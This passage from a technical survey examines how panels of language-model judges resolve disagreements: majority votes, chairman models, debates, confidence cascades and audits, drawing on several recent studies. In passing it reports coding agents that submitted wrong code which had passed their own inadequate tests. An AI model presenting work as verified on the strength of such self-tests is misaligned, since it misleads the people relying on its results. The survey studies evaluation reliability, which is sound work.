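Three graduate students labelled the responses, and the majority label served as the reference. On four of the datasets, DAFE's kappa with these labels was higher than any single judge's for every model in the main comparison. Because DAFE is equivalent to majority voting, this is evidence for majority voting but doesn't show whether a chairman would do better.

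Badshah and Sajjad also ran an ordinary majority vote with the same three judges. On most datasets its results matched DAFE's almost exactly, as they should, because the two rules always give the same result on the same verdicts. The largest gap was on trivia answers by the model Mixtral, where the majority vote had a kappa of 0.90 and DAFE had 0.76. This gap must have a cause other than the voting rule, such as separate runs or a mistake in processing the results. Badshah and Sajjad attribute such gaps to rare cases in which the first two judges and the arbitrator all make errors, but those errors would have lowered the accuracy of the ordinary vote equally.

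### One review from each side

The United Nations University (UNU) uses a chairman in a tool that reviews academic papers in bulk. According to UNU's *From Months to Days*, the tool was meant for a call for papers that brings in 500 submissions when perhaps a dozen qualified reviewers are available.

For each paper, one model assesses the text separately on each criterion, such as empirical rigour or originality, and a second model combines the assessments into a review with a score out of 100. By default, a score below 50 means "reject", 50 to 69 "revise and resubmit", 70 to 84 "accept with revisions", and 85 or more "accept". The user repeats the process with different models, and a script lists the papers whose recommendations differ.

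These thresholds determine when the chairman, which UNU calls the judge, has to decide. Scores of 69 and 70 count as a conflict because they produce different recommendations. Scores of 50 and 69 are much further apart but produce the same recommendation, so they don't go to the judge.

For each conflict, the script forms two groups of reviews and sends the judge the highest-scoring review from each. UNU's *Adjudication Logic* calls these reviews "champions" and gives an example with three reviews of one paper. One recommends "reject" with a score of 40.4, and two recommend "revise and resubmit" with scores of 64.0 and 62.0. The judge receives only the 40.4 and 64.0 reviews, so it sees one review for each recommendation even though the reviews split two to one.

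According to UNU's user guide, the judge also reads the first 400,000 characters of the paper and sees each review's scores and which models wrote it. It then returns its own recommendation, a rationale, and a statement of which review was better, or "neither". So the judge can disagree with both reviews, unlike a chairman that can only select one.

The score measures how good the paper is, not how well the reviewer argued, so, contrary to the guide, choosing the highest-scoring review from each side doesn't ensure that the judge sees that side's best arguments. In UNU's second example, two reviews recommend "reject" with scores of 45.0 and 41.0, and two recommend "revise and resubmit" with 65.0 and 68.0. The judge receives the 45.0 and the 68.0, the more favorable review from each side, and never sees the harshest critic's objections. Choosing the lowest score on the "reject" side would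 at least treat the two sides symmetrically.

UNU's documents also give different rules for forming the groups. In *Adjudication Logic*, "reject" and "revise and resubmit" are on opposing sides. The user guide puts both on the reject side, against "accept" and "accept with revisions". Under the guide's rule, all the reviews in both examples would belong to one group, and the judge would have no second review to compare. The guide also lists GPT-4o as the default judge in one place and two different DeepSeek models in others. To reproduce a verdict, an evaluator would need to know both the grouping rule and the judge model.

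UNU's *Announcing the Open-Source Release of the Agentic Paper Review System* says that people make the final decisions on papers, and *From Months to Days* treats a conflict between models as a reason for human reviewers to look more closely. The user guide, however, calls the judge's decision final and authoritative and says it saves the user from reading all the conflicts. UNU recommends regularly comparing AI evaluations with expert judgements, but its documentation gives no such comparison for the judge.

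### GPT-6 Astra on 145 disputed cases

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a more carefully specified chairman. The researchers tested AI agents on finite element analysis, a numerical method that engineers use to calculate how structures deform and vibrate. The agents often submitted wrong code that had passed their own tests. To find out why, the researchers had a panel classify the flaws in the agents' testing in 249 failed submissions.

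The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 separately examined each case. They could assign several of six failure labels, such as testing too few situations, or repeating the same mistake in the code and in the test. Each judge gave a short reason for every label and marked whether it was uncertain. Separate codes covered agents that had done no testing and failures outside the six categories.
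2. If all three judges returned exactly the same set of labels, that set became final. This happened in 104 cases.
3. The other 145 cases went to GPT-6 Astra. It received the task, a record of the agent's work, the submitted code, a correct implementation, the test results and the definitions of the labels. It also received the three judges' labels, reasons and uncertainty marks, with anonymous identifiers in place of the names of the judges and of the model that wrote the code.
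4. GPT-6 Astra reassessed the evidence and could keep, remove or add labels, including labels that no judge had assigned. Its instructions prohibited majority voting and deference to any particular judge. Its classification was final.

If a model's reply was invalid, the software asked again, up to three attempts in all.

The chairman, GPT-6 Astra, decided 58% of the cases, a large share for a panel of recent models. The definition of a split explains much of this, because a difference on any one label sent the whole case to the chairman. Agreement on individual labels was moderate to high, with values of Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters, between 0.55 and 0.88. But if all three judges agreed on each of the six labels 90% of the time, and agreement on each label was independent of the rest, they would return identical sets of labels in only 53% of cases. Sending the chairman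 only the disputed labels would have left it less to decide.

Three judges can't tie on whether a label applies, so a majority vote could have decided every one of these labels. Hamdi and colleagues do not report what the majority votes were or how often GPT-6 Astra overrode them. The three judges assigned an average of 1.75 failure labels per case, and adjudication raised the average to 1.94. All six labels became more common, with inadequate test coverage, for example, rising from 68.1% to 73.1%. GPT-6 Astra may have found failures that every judge missed, or it may have sided with whichever judge listed the most. A majority vote might also have raised some of the counts.

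Human labels could have shown which classifications were right. The researchers read more than 20 failed cases while writing the label definitions, but they report no human check of the final labels. They acknowledge that the judges and the adjudicator may have misclassified some cases. The procedure is well documented, but it provides no evidence that GPT-6 Astra's classifications were more accurate than those from a vote.

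### Debates and moderators

In a debate, the judges read one another's arguments and can revise their verdicts. On the museum question, Judges 1 and 2 would see the quotation from the website and might switch to "incorrect". The panel could then return a unanimous verdict without a chairman. However, Judge 3 could instead yield to the confident arguments of the other two judges. A chairman doesn't change the original verdicts, so the evaluator can compare the chairman's decision with the majority vote. After a debate, the evaluator can compare the final verdict with the original majority vote only if it saved the judges' first verdicts.

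Some systems combine a jury that debates with a chairman. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks long answers. One model breaks the answer into separate factual claims. A jury of models playing different professional roles then searches for evidence on each claim, debates it and marks it true or false. A "judge agent" turns the jury's verdicts into one verdict per claim. That agent does a chairman's job, but the verdicts it receives are no longer independent, because the jurors have debated them. If the final result is better than a simple vote, the improvement could come from the search, the debate or the judge agent, and an evaluator would have to test each separately to know which.

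A moderator manages the discussion, and may decide who speaks next, point out an unanswered question, or end the debate. Some moderators do this without seeing the item being judged, as in the Reasoning Jury system. Such a moderator could ask Judges 1 and 2 to respond to the quotation about 1976, but it would have no basis for deciding when the museum opened. Papers also use "moderator" for chairmen, so a reader has to check whether the model sees the item and whether it returns a verdict.

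### A procedure for split items

The pseudocode below calls a chairman on split items only. It assumes that each judge gives one label and a reason.

```
function assess(item, rubric, judges, chairman, allowed_labels):

    votes = []
    for judge in judges:
        v = ask(judge, item, rubric), up to 3 attempts until valid
        if v is still invalid:
            return {votes, status: "incomplete panel"}
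        add v to votes

    majority = label with more than half the votes, or NONE

    if all labels in votes are the same:
        return {votes, majority, status: "unanimous"}

    packet = copy of the labels and reasons in votes
    remove model and company names from packet
    shuffle packet, then name its entries A, B, C, ...

    c = ask(chairman, item, rubric, packet), up to 3 attempts until valid
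    if c is still invalid:
        return {votes, majority, status: "chairman failed"}

    return {votes, majority, chairman: c, status: "split"}

# valid = the label is in allowed_labels and the reason is not empty
```

Shuffling keeps any one judge from always benefiting from its position. The evaluator should save the shuffled order and the exact text sent to the chairman so that someone else can repeat the call. The evaluator also has to remove names from the judges' reasons, in case a judge mentions which model it is.

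The software prompts the chairman again only when its reply is in the wrong format. If it also did so after a surprising verdict, the evaluator could repeat the request until the chairman gave the expected answer. After three invalid replies, the software keeps the majority verdict for that item and records that the chairman failed. It records a judge's failure under a separate status because a missing vote can change the majority, as malformed verdicts did for Jain and colleagues.

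On the museum answer, the chairman might receive Judge 3's verdict and quotation as entry A and the two "correct" verdicts as B and C. If the chairman returned "incorrect", the function would store that verdict alongside the majority's "correct" without choosing between them. The evaluator could later count the overrides and check them against reference labels.

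## How good must the chairman be, and which cases should it see?

A chairman that decides split items makes a panel more accurate only if it is right on those items more often than the majority is. Its accuracy on unanimous items has no effect, because the panel's verdict stands there. Let $s$ be the share of items that are split, $m$ the majority's accuracy on them and $c$ the chairman's accuracy on them. If $u$ is the panel's accuracy on unanimous items, then:

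$$\text{accuracy with a vote} = (1-s)\,u + s\,m$$

$$\text{accuracy with a chairman} = (1-s)\,u + s\,c$$

$$\text{gain} = s\,(c-m)$$

The gain also equals the number of corrections minus the number of corruptions, divided by the total number of items. An evaluator can therefore calculate it with reference labels for the overrides alone.

### What a 2–1 vote is worth

For three independent judges with the same accuracy $p$ and two possible labels, $m$ is equal to $p$. Exactly two judges are right with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and exactly one is right with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. These are the only ways to split, and the majority is right in the former case, so:

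$$m = \frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)} = p$$

When a panel splits 2–1, the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority's votes, so the majority verdict is weak evidence, no stronger than a single judge's verdict. A chairman only has to be better than one judge to improve on it.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they split on 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 48% of items. Majority voting gets 80% of those split items right, and its accuracy across all items is 89.6%. A chairman that decides the split items instead raises overall accuracy to 92.0% if it is right on 85% of them and lowers it to 87.2% if it is right on 75%. Either way, the change is 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 percentage points.

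On a larger panel, some splits are much stronger evidence than others. With five such judges, a 3–2 vote is again only as reliable as one judge, but a 4–1 vote has a margin of three votes and is right 98.5% of the time. If the 85% chairman decided every split on this panel, overall accuracy would gain 1.3 points from the 3–2 votes but lose 5.6 points from the 4–1 votes, so the chairman should decide only the 3–2 votes.

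Shared errors also make it harder for a chairman to help. In the earlier example of three 80% judges with a shared blind spot, the shared failures are all unanimous, so the judges split on only 26.7% of items, and the majority is right on 88.9% of those splits. The 85% chairman now lowers the panel's accuracy by 1.0 point. Even a chairman that was right on every split would raise accuracy only from 86.9% to 89.9%, because the shared errors would never reach it.

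### Split items are harder than average

These examples assume that all items outside the blind spot are equally hard. Real judges tend to disagree on hard items, and a chairman is likely to find the same items hard. An evaluator therefore can't infer $c$ from a model's overall accuracy.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for both kinds of item. It tests whether AI agents notice risks and act safely when they use tools, for example to delete files or send messages. Five judges labelled the agents' reasoning and actions. To check the judges, three people independently labelled each of 243 items, and reviewers settled unresolved cases. The table shows how often each judge matched the final human label.

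| | All items (243) | Unanimous (86) | Contested (140) | Tied (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.1% | 97.7% | 60.7% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 97.7% | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 97.7% | 55.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 97.7% | 47.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 97.7% | 44.3% | 41.2% |

On the 140 contested items, the judges disagreed but one label had the most votes. That label was right on 89 items (63.6%). Gemini was right on 60.7% of them, compared with 74.1% overall, so letting it decide the contested items would have reduced the number of correct verdicts by four. Gemini would have been more useful as a tie-breaker, since it was right on 11 of the 17 ties.

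A difference of four items is small. Gemini was also on the panel and had not read the other judges' reasons, and a chairman that reads them might do better. Shang and colleagues chose the sample to include many disagreements, so the judges would probably split less often in ordinary use. Still, the drop from 97.7% to about 60% is too large to ignore when choosing a chairman.

The best chairman may also depend on the question. Gemini was the most accurate judge of what kind of action an agent had taken (84.4%), but Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate on whether the action was safe (77.4% against Gemini's 73.8%).

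Measuring $c$ well takes many labels, because the chairman's verdict differs from the majority's only when it overrides them. Suppose a chairman overrides 20 of 100 split items, with 12 corrections and 8 corruptions. It is four percentage points more accurate than the majority on the split items, but a chairman that made 20 overrides at random, each with an even chance of being right, would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. About 15 of the 20 overrides would have to be corrections to make luck an unlikely explanation.

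### When should an independent chairman overrule the panel?

If the chairman judges the item without seeing the votes, the evaluator can treat its verdict as one more vote with a larger weight. Suppose a judge has accuracy $p$ on both labels. It returns "correct" $p/(1-p)$ times as often when the answer is correct as when it is incorrect. Each vote for "correct" therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each independent vote is:

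$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The label with the larger total weight is the more probable one, provided that both labels were equally likely at the start.

A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a chairman that is right 90% of the time gets ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A 2–1 majority has a net weight of only 0.85, so a chairman that disagrees with it should overrule it, and will be right in 79% of such cases. Three unanimous judges have a combined weight of 2.54, so their verdict should stand even when the chairman disagrees, although it is right in only 59% of those cases.

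The starting odds can change the decision. If 80% of the answers in a test are correct, the evaluator should add ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the weight for "correct" before counting any votes. A 2–1 vote for "correct" then totals 2.23, just enough to outweigh a chairman that returns "incorrect". The chairman should still overrule a 2–1 vote for "incorrect" when it returns "correct".

This formula stops working once the chairman has read the votes. Its verdict then partly reflects those votes, so combining the two counts the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, the chairman always copies the majority. With three independent 70% judges, it would be right 78.4% of the time, and the formula would give it a weight of 1.29, more than any judge on the panel. Its weight should be zero, because its verdict adds no information to the votes.

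A chairman may still need to read the judges' reasons, as in the museum example. If it does, its overall accuracy no longer determines how much weight it should get, so the evaluator has to measure how often its overrides are right, preferably separately for each vote count.

### Why not use the strong model alone?

If one model is good enough to settle the panel's disagreements, the evaluator could drop the panel and let that model judge everything. On split items, an independent chairman gives the same verdict with or without a panel. The two designs differ only on unanimous items, where the panel's verdict replaces the strong model's. If $c_u$ is the strong model's accuracy on those items, the panel adds:

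$$(1-s)\,(u - c_u)$$

Three independent judges, each 70% accurate, all agree on 37% of items and are right on 92.7% of those. If a 90% accurate chairman decides the remaining items, the panel and chairman together are right 91.0% of the time, only one percentage point more than the chairman alone. A majority vote without the chairman would be right 78.4% of the time.

Whether that point is worth paying for depends on the price of the models. In this example, the evaluator pays for three judges on every item and the chairman on 63% of them. That is cheaper than using the chairman alone on every item only if the chairman costs more than about eight times as much as one judge.

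An evaluator may have other reasons to keep the panel. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) suggests that an audit protocol might require verdicts from several providers, or that a panel might cope better if one model changes or becomes unavailable. The paper didn't test these benefits, and its accuracy results favour a single judge.

### When one changed vote matters

Shu had seven judges mark 3,241 computer programs as correct or incorrect. The reference label was "correct" if the program passed a full set of tests. Instead of using a chairman model, Shu ran about a fifth of the tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result.

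On a panel with an odd number of judges, replacing one vote can change the verdict only if the majority is ahead by a single vote. A 4–3 vote can become 3–4, but a 5–2 vote can narrow only to 4–3. With an even number of judges, the effect also depends on how the evaluator treats ties. If a tie counts as "incorrect", changing one of six votes can reverse the verdict when the vote is 3–3 or 4–2 for "correct", but not when it is 4–2 for "incorrect".

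This limit applies when the evaluator gives the extra model one judge's place on the panel, so calling that model on wider margins wastes money. The limit doesn't apply to a chairman with the final say, which can reverse any vote.

One of the programs correctly counted how many $n$-digit numbers start or end with 1, using the formula 18 × 10^(n−2) and a special case for one-digit numbers. Four judges rejected it, one after making a mistake in its own derivation. The program passed the partial test, which reversed the verdict.

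The panel split 4–3 on 525 programs (16.2%). The majority was right on 62.1% of these and the partial test on 81.7%. If the test replaces a judge in the majority, it decides every 4–3 split, and the gain formula gives 0.162 × 19.6 = 3.2 points, which matches the improvement Shu measured. When the test replaced a judge at random, the gain fell to 1.8 points, because the replaced judge was in the majority only four times in seven.

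| Rule | Programs on which it uses the partial test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 82.4% |
| Test replaces a vote on randomly chosen programs | 16.2% | 82.7% |
| Test decides the 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 85.6% |
| Best judge alone | 0% | 87.2% |
| Partial test alone | 100% | 87.6% |

Choosing programs with close votes was far better than choosing them at random. But the best judge, GLM-5-Turbo, was more accurate alone than the panel was with the test. Identifying the best judge requires reference labels, as does checking whether a chairman is good enough.

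The chairman also could not have corrected most of the panel's errors, because only 199 of the 569 were on 4–3 votes. Even a perfect decision on every 4–3 vote would have left accuracy at 88.6%.

The 3.2-point gain probably overstates what a chairman model would achieve. The partial test drew its tests from the full set that determined the reference label, so it could never reject a program that the full set passed. The judges often made that error on close votes. A chairman model wrongly accepts some programs and wrongly rejects others, and it may share the judges' reasons for rejecting correct ones.

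### Escalating when one judge is unsure

An evaluator can use disagreement to select cases only after collecting several judgements of every item. A cheaper method, called a cascade, starts with one judge that reports its confidence. The evaluator accepts the confident verdicts and sends the remaining cases to a stronger judge.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gave this approach a statistical guarantee. It sets the confidence threshold using a sample of items with human labels, so that the verdicts the cascade accepts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. It also introduced Simulated Annotators, a way to estimate a judge's confidence without external supervision. The cascade often agreed with people more closely than the strongest judge did. The method of setting a threshold is still current, although the models tested are obsolete. Any such guarantee depends on new items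 resembling the labelled sample, and it covers only agreement with people, who are sometimes wrong.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested escalation with recent models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Their first judge was JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. They used the highest probability as JEV's confidence. The stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra, cost 277 times as much per verdict and did not see JEV's output.

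The gain formula also applies here, with the first judge in place of the majority. JEV's confidence was below 0.9 on 22.8% of 4,850 items. GPT-6 Astra was right on 75.0% of those low-confidence items and JEV on 67.7%, so escalation gained 0.228 × 7.3 = 1.7 points over JEV alone. GPT-6 Astra was right on 90.0% of all 4,850 items, so its overall accuracy again overstates $c$.

JEV and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally accurate on the items JEV kept, at 94.7% and 94.4%. The cascade therefore scored 90.2%, barely more than GPT-6 Astra alone, but at a third of the cost. On the same items, a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol also saved money and scored 91.2%, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

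Li and colleagues chose their threshold after seeing some labelled items, then tested it on 1,610 new pairs of answers. The cascade was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra, at 41% of GPT-6 Astra's cost. It escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which included 85% of those JEV got wrong. Most of the pairs came from RewardBench, where JEV was already as good as GPT-6 Astra. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions with checkable answers, the cascade escalated 65% of pairs and was 0.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

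The researchers also ran a live test on 570 pairs from two sets of hard questions, using a protocol they had fixed in advance. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of pairs. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

For that test, they set each threshold with 100 labelled pairs from the same source. They chose the cheapest threshold that kept the estimated loss relative to GPT-6 Astra within two points, even at the lower, pessimistic end of a confidence interval. In simulations, thresholds chosen this way exceeded the two-point limit about 5% of the time, compared with 40% to 50% for thresholds chosen using the average loss.

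A confidence threshold can't help when a judge's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, and some judges' confidence is a poor guide to their errors. On RewardBench, JEV was at least 90% confident in 21% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 41% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini were the first judge, a 0.9 threshold would let more than half its errors through. JEV's confidence was also less reliable when the worse answer was more elaborately written. On 200 general chatbot responses without reference text, JEV was right on only 53.5% but had a mean confidence of 0.91.

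### Checking the labels on disputed items

An evaluator who measures $c$ also needs sound reference labels on disputed items, where the labels are most likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues checked the labels in a subset of 990 items. One of them reviewed all 163 items on which JEV or GPT-6 Astra had contradicted the dataset's label, plus 20 others as a control. The reviewer saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts. A language model then flagged some of the reviewer's decisions for one of the researchers to settle.

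On JudgeBench, the two judges disagreed on 69 items. The review favoured GPT-6 Astra on 57 of them, JEV on one, and neither on 11. This confirmed the large gap between the judges that the dataset's labels had already shown.

The review reversed the result on HaluEval, where a judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. According to the dataset's labels, JEV was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Astra on the subset's 240 answers. With the reviewer's labels, GPT-6 Astra was right on 98.3% and JEV on 95.8%. Both judges had disagreed with the dataset's label on 26 answers, and the reviewer found that the evidence did not support that label on 24 of them.

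A chairman could therefore look useless because the labels are wrong. If it corrects a majority that matches a mistaken label, the evaluator will count the correction as a corruption. This review had only one main reviewer, who belonged to the research team, and it could not find mistaken labels that both judges had accepted. But it shows that an evaluator should have someone check the labels on overrides before concluding that a chairman makes verdicts worse.

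### Judges that repeat each other's mistakes

A stronger judge can correct only the errors it doesn't share. On JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 Astra judged 60 of those items correctly. The other 15 would remain wrong whatever threshold the evaluator set.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found much more overlap when JEV scored essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. Its authors, Rao and Callison-Burch, took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and compared them with the verdicts of three cheaper language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50%, an estimate based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

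More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors. The three cheaper judges repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Among items that several people had scored, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on items where those people disagreed. The judges may also have lacked scoring conventions that the human raters had learned. But if an evaluator uses the human labels as the standard, these verdicts still count as errors, and a second judge changed almost none of them.

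Cascades that started with JEV therefore gained little. With thresholds chosen on half the data and tested on the other half, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, and the cascades did worse than that judge on six of nine datasets. But on seven of the nine, a cascade could match the best language-model judge at less than half its cost.

This study largely agrees with *JEV-as-a-Judge*, though it looks more pessimistic. Both found that cascades save money but are little more accurate than the best available judge. They also agree about confident errors. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, Li and colleagues found that JEV and GPT-6 Astra were right or wrong together on all but two. GPT-6 Astra was much more helpful on JudgeBench, where JEV was often unsure and a stronger model could work out the answer. A chairman is likely to help most with such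 disputes, and least where the judges all apply the same doubtful standard.

### Random audits of unanimous items

Neither disagreement nor low confidence will reveal an error that every judge makes confidently. To estimate how many such errors there are, an evaluator has to check a random sample of the unanimous items.

The human labels in *AURA-Eval* give an idea of what such an audit might find. The five judges were unanimous on 86 items and wrong on two of them, or 2.3%. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8%, which is 60 to 800 wrong verdicts per 10,000 unanimous items. The unanimous items also weren't randomly selected, since Shang and colleagues balanced the sample across types of question and label. A low rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, and on one of Kohli's datasets, nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items.

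Even if an audit of 100 random unanimous items finds no errors, the error rate among unanimous items could be as high as 3%.

Even a good chairman can lower a panel's accuracy if its overrides of unanimous verdicts are accepted automatically. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 10,000 items and wrong on 200 of them. An independent chairman that is right 95% of the time would correct 190 of the errors but overturn 490 correct verdicts, so only 28% of its overrides would be right. Accuracy on these items would fall from 98% to 95%. Sending the 680 items on which the chairman disagrees with the panel to a person would still be useful.

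A chairman that shares the judges' mistakes would flag fewer cases and miss the errors the audit is meant to find. The audit therefore needs a person, or a check such as running a program or looking up the museum's opening date in its archive. The audit covers only a sample, so it will correct few errors directly. The evaluator would use it mainly to estimate how many errors the panel makes when no judge objects.

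## Does a chairman beat voting in experiments?

In the most detailed recent experiment, a chairman was far more accurate than a strict majority vote, but not clearly better than a looser voting rule or the panel's best model working alone. Several other studies tested debates or trained models instead of a chairman, and few made all the comparisons needed to tell whether the extra step was worthwhile.

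### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a panel with a chairman is right on 85% of items and the panel's majority vote is right on 80%. The chairman may have weighed the verdicts well, but the gain could also have come from a stronger model, a poor voting rule or a larger budget. To separate these causes, an experiment should compare the chairman with:

- a majority vote on the same verdicts. If the judges answer afresh for each method, chance differences between runs can look like an effect of the method, as may have happened with DAFE.
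- votes with other thresholds. On a panel that looks for errors, for instance, one or two reports out of five may be enough.
- the best single judge on the panel.
- the chairman model alone, without the judges' verdicts. If it also scores 85%, the panel added nothing.
- a vote that costs as much as the chairman. The money for a chairman or a ten-round debate could instead buy more judges, or several verdicts from each.

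The researchers should also choose the threshold, the best judge and the chairman on one set of labelled items and compare them on another. If they pick the best of five chairmen using the same items they report results on, some of its lead will be due to chance.

### Finding the faulty step

Wang, Singh and colleagues at Amazon made most of these comparisons in *Reasoning Jury* (2026). They had panels look for faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The main dataset, Hard2Verify, contains 200 solutions by frontier models to recent competition problems. Each solution has about nine steps, and human annotators marked about four of them as faulty. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as faulty.

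Step 3 of one solution claimed that every root of an equation, apart from 1, always has an absolute value below 1, and the argument depended on this claim. But in the simplest case the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, which has −2 as a root. A judge caught the mistake, cited step 3, quoted the claim and rated the error as fatal.

Each judge first worked alone and returned a list of defects like this one. For scoring, Wang and colleagues reduced each list to a yes or no for every step. They then combined the lists in two ways that each used another model.

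In the first, called consolidation, a chairman received the problem, the solution and all the judges' findings. Its instructions were to check each finding against the solution, merge duplicates and add any defects the judges had missed. The instructions also included the words "head-count is not evidence".

In the second, deliberation, a moderator ran a debate without seeing the problem or the solution. It chose who spoke next and which disagreement they should address, and the judges reread the solution before replying. The debate ended when the judges all agreed, began to repeat themselves or went a full round without a new argument. The moderator then wrote the final list, which included every defect that a majority of judges had endorsed and any that one judge had raised and nobody had contested. This rule counts silence as agreement, so a defect can pass with much less support than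 a majority vote requires.

Wang and colleagues kept the moderator away from the solution so that it would not become an extra judge with control over who speaks. They did not test whether this made a difference.

### Balanced F1

The study's main measure is Balanced F1, which combines two rates. Recall, $R$, is the share of faulty steps that the panel flags. Specificity, $S$, is the share of sound steps that it leaves unflagged. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which the paper gives on a scale of 0 to 100:

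$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2RS}{R+S}$$

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, so it stays low if either rate is low. One panel's majority vote flagged 38.2% of faulty steps and left 97.8% of sound steps alone. The ordinary average of those rates is 68.0%, but the Balanced F1 is 54.9. Most steps are sound, so a panel that never flagged anything would be right on most of them, but its Balanced F1 would be 0.

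### Results for four mixed panels

The frontier panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The second panel was the same without GPT-5.4. The other two panels each had five open-weight models, larger ones on one panel and mostly smaller ones on the other. Every method used the same initial findings from the judges. The union method counts a step as faulty if any judge flags it.

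| Panel | Consolidation | Deliberation | Majority vote | Union | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 83.2 | 84.4 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 83.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| Frontier without GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 73.7 (Opus 4.6) |
| Large open-weight | 78.8 | 80.2 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 69.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Small and medium open-weight | 79.3 | 80.8 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 65.4 (gpt-oss-120b) |

Consolidation beat the majority vote by 8 to 24 points on every panel, and deliberation beat the vote by slightly more. These gaps are too large to be noise. The case for a chairman would look overwhelming if these were the only comparisons reported.

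Consolidation beat the union by 1.7 points on the frontier panel and fell short of it by 0.1 to 0.7 points on the other three. Deliberation beat the union by 0.9 to 2.9 points on three panels and fell short by 0.3 on the fourth. The 95% confidence intervals of the chaired scores extend about three points either way, so none of these differences is clearly real. A paired comparison on the same solutions might be more precise.

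A few lines of code can merge the judges' lists without a chairman. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that most of the gain in accuracy comes from pooling independent findings.

### Why the majority vote did so badly

On the two open-weight panels, six of the nine different judges missed more than half of the faulty steps. A majority vote could not make up for these misses, as with the lenient judges that Jain and colleagues tested. The table shows the results for the panel of small and medium models.

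| | Average judge | Majority vote | Consolidation | Deliberation | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps flagged | 40.6% | 38.2% | 71.3% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 5.9% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 15.4% | 19.7% |

If five judges each flag 40% of faulty steps and act independently, at least three of them will flag a given faulty step only 32% of the time, but at least one will flag it 92% of the time. The real judges' findings overlapped more than independent judges' would. This overlap raised the share of faulty steps caught by majority vote and lowered the share caught by the union, which counts every step that any judge flagged. The majority vote still caught fewer faulty steps than the average judge.

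When judges list the errors in a long solution, instead of marking an answer right or wrong, a judge that leaves out step 7 may have examined the step and found it sound, or may have overlooked it. A majority vote counts both as votes that the step is sound. Two judges may also find the same mistake but disagree about which later steps depend on it, which splits their votes on those steps.

A minority veto suits judges that miss many errors but raise few false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested thresholds of one judge (the union) and of more than half the panel. They did not report results for a threshold of two judges out of five, but that threshold might have removed many of the union's false alarms without a chairman.

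### Fewer false alarms

On the same panel, the chairman flagged 71.3% of faulty steps and the union 78.5%. But the chairman flagged only 10.7% of sound steps, compared with the union's 19.7%. The dataset has roughly 780 faulty steps and 1,080 sound ones, so the chairman raised about 97 fewer false alarms than the union and made about 56 fewer correct flags.

That improves plain accuracy, the share of all steps classified correctly, from 79.5% with the union to 81.8% with consolidation. Consolidation had higher plain accuracy than the union for all four panels, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, but lower Balanced F1 for three of them. Balanced F1 gives the faulty steps as much total weight as the sound ones even though there are fewer of them, so each missed error counts for more.

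Which measure matters more depends on the purpose. Someone discarding flawed solutions from a large training set can tolerate false alarms and would probably prefer the union. If a person has to check every flag, the chairman's shorter list saves time.

The chairman's list is also easier to use because it merges duplicates and gives one explanation for each defect. Wang and colleagues tested whether such explanations help. The model Nemotron 3 Super wrote 1,920 solutions to contest problems, a jury flagged 877 of them, and the model tried those problems again. It got 71.2% right when it was told only which steps were faulty and 76.2% when it also received the explanations and severity ratings. However, the judges write explanations before any chairman is involved, and the researchers did not test whether the judges' unedited lists would have helped as much.

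### Against the best model alone

GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone. The frontier panel, which included GPT-5.4, scored 83.2 with consolidation and 84.4 with deliberation, so four more judges and a chairman made almost no difference. Cutting this panel from five judges to two didn't lower its deliberation score.

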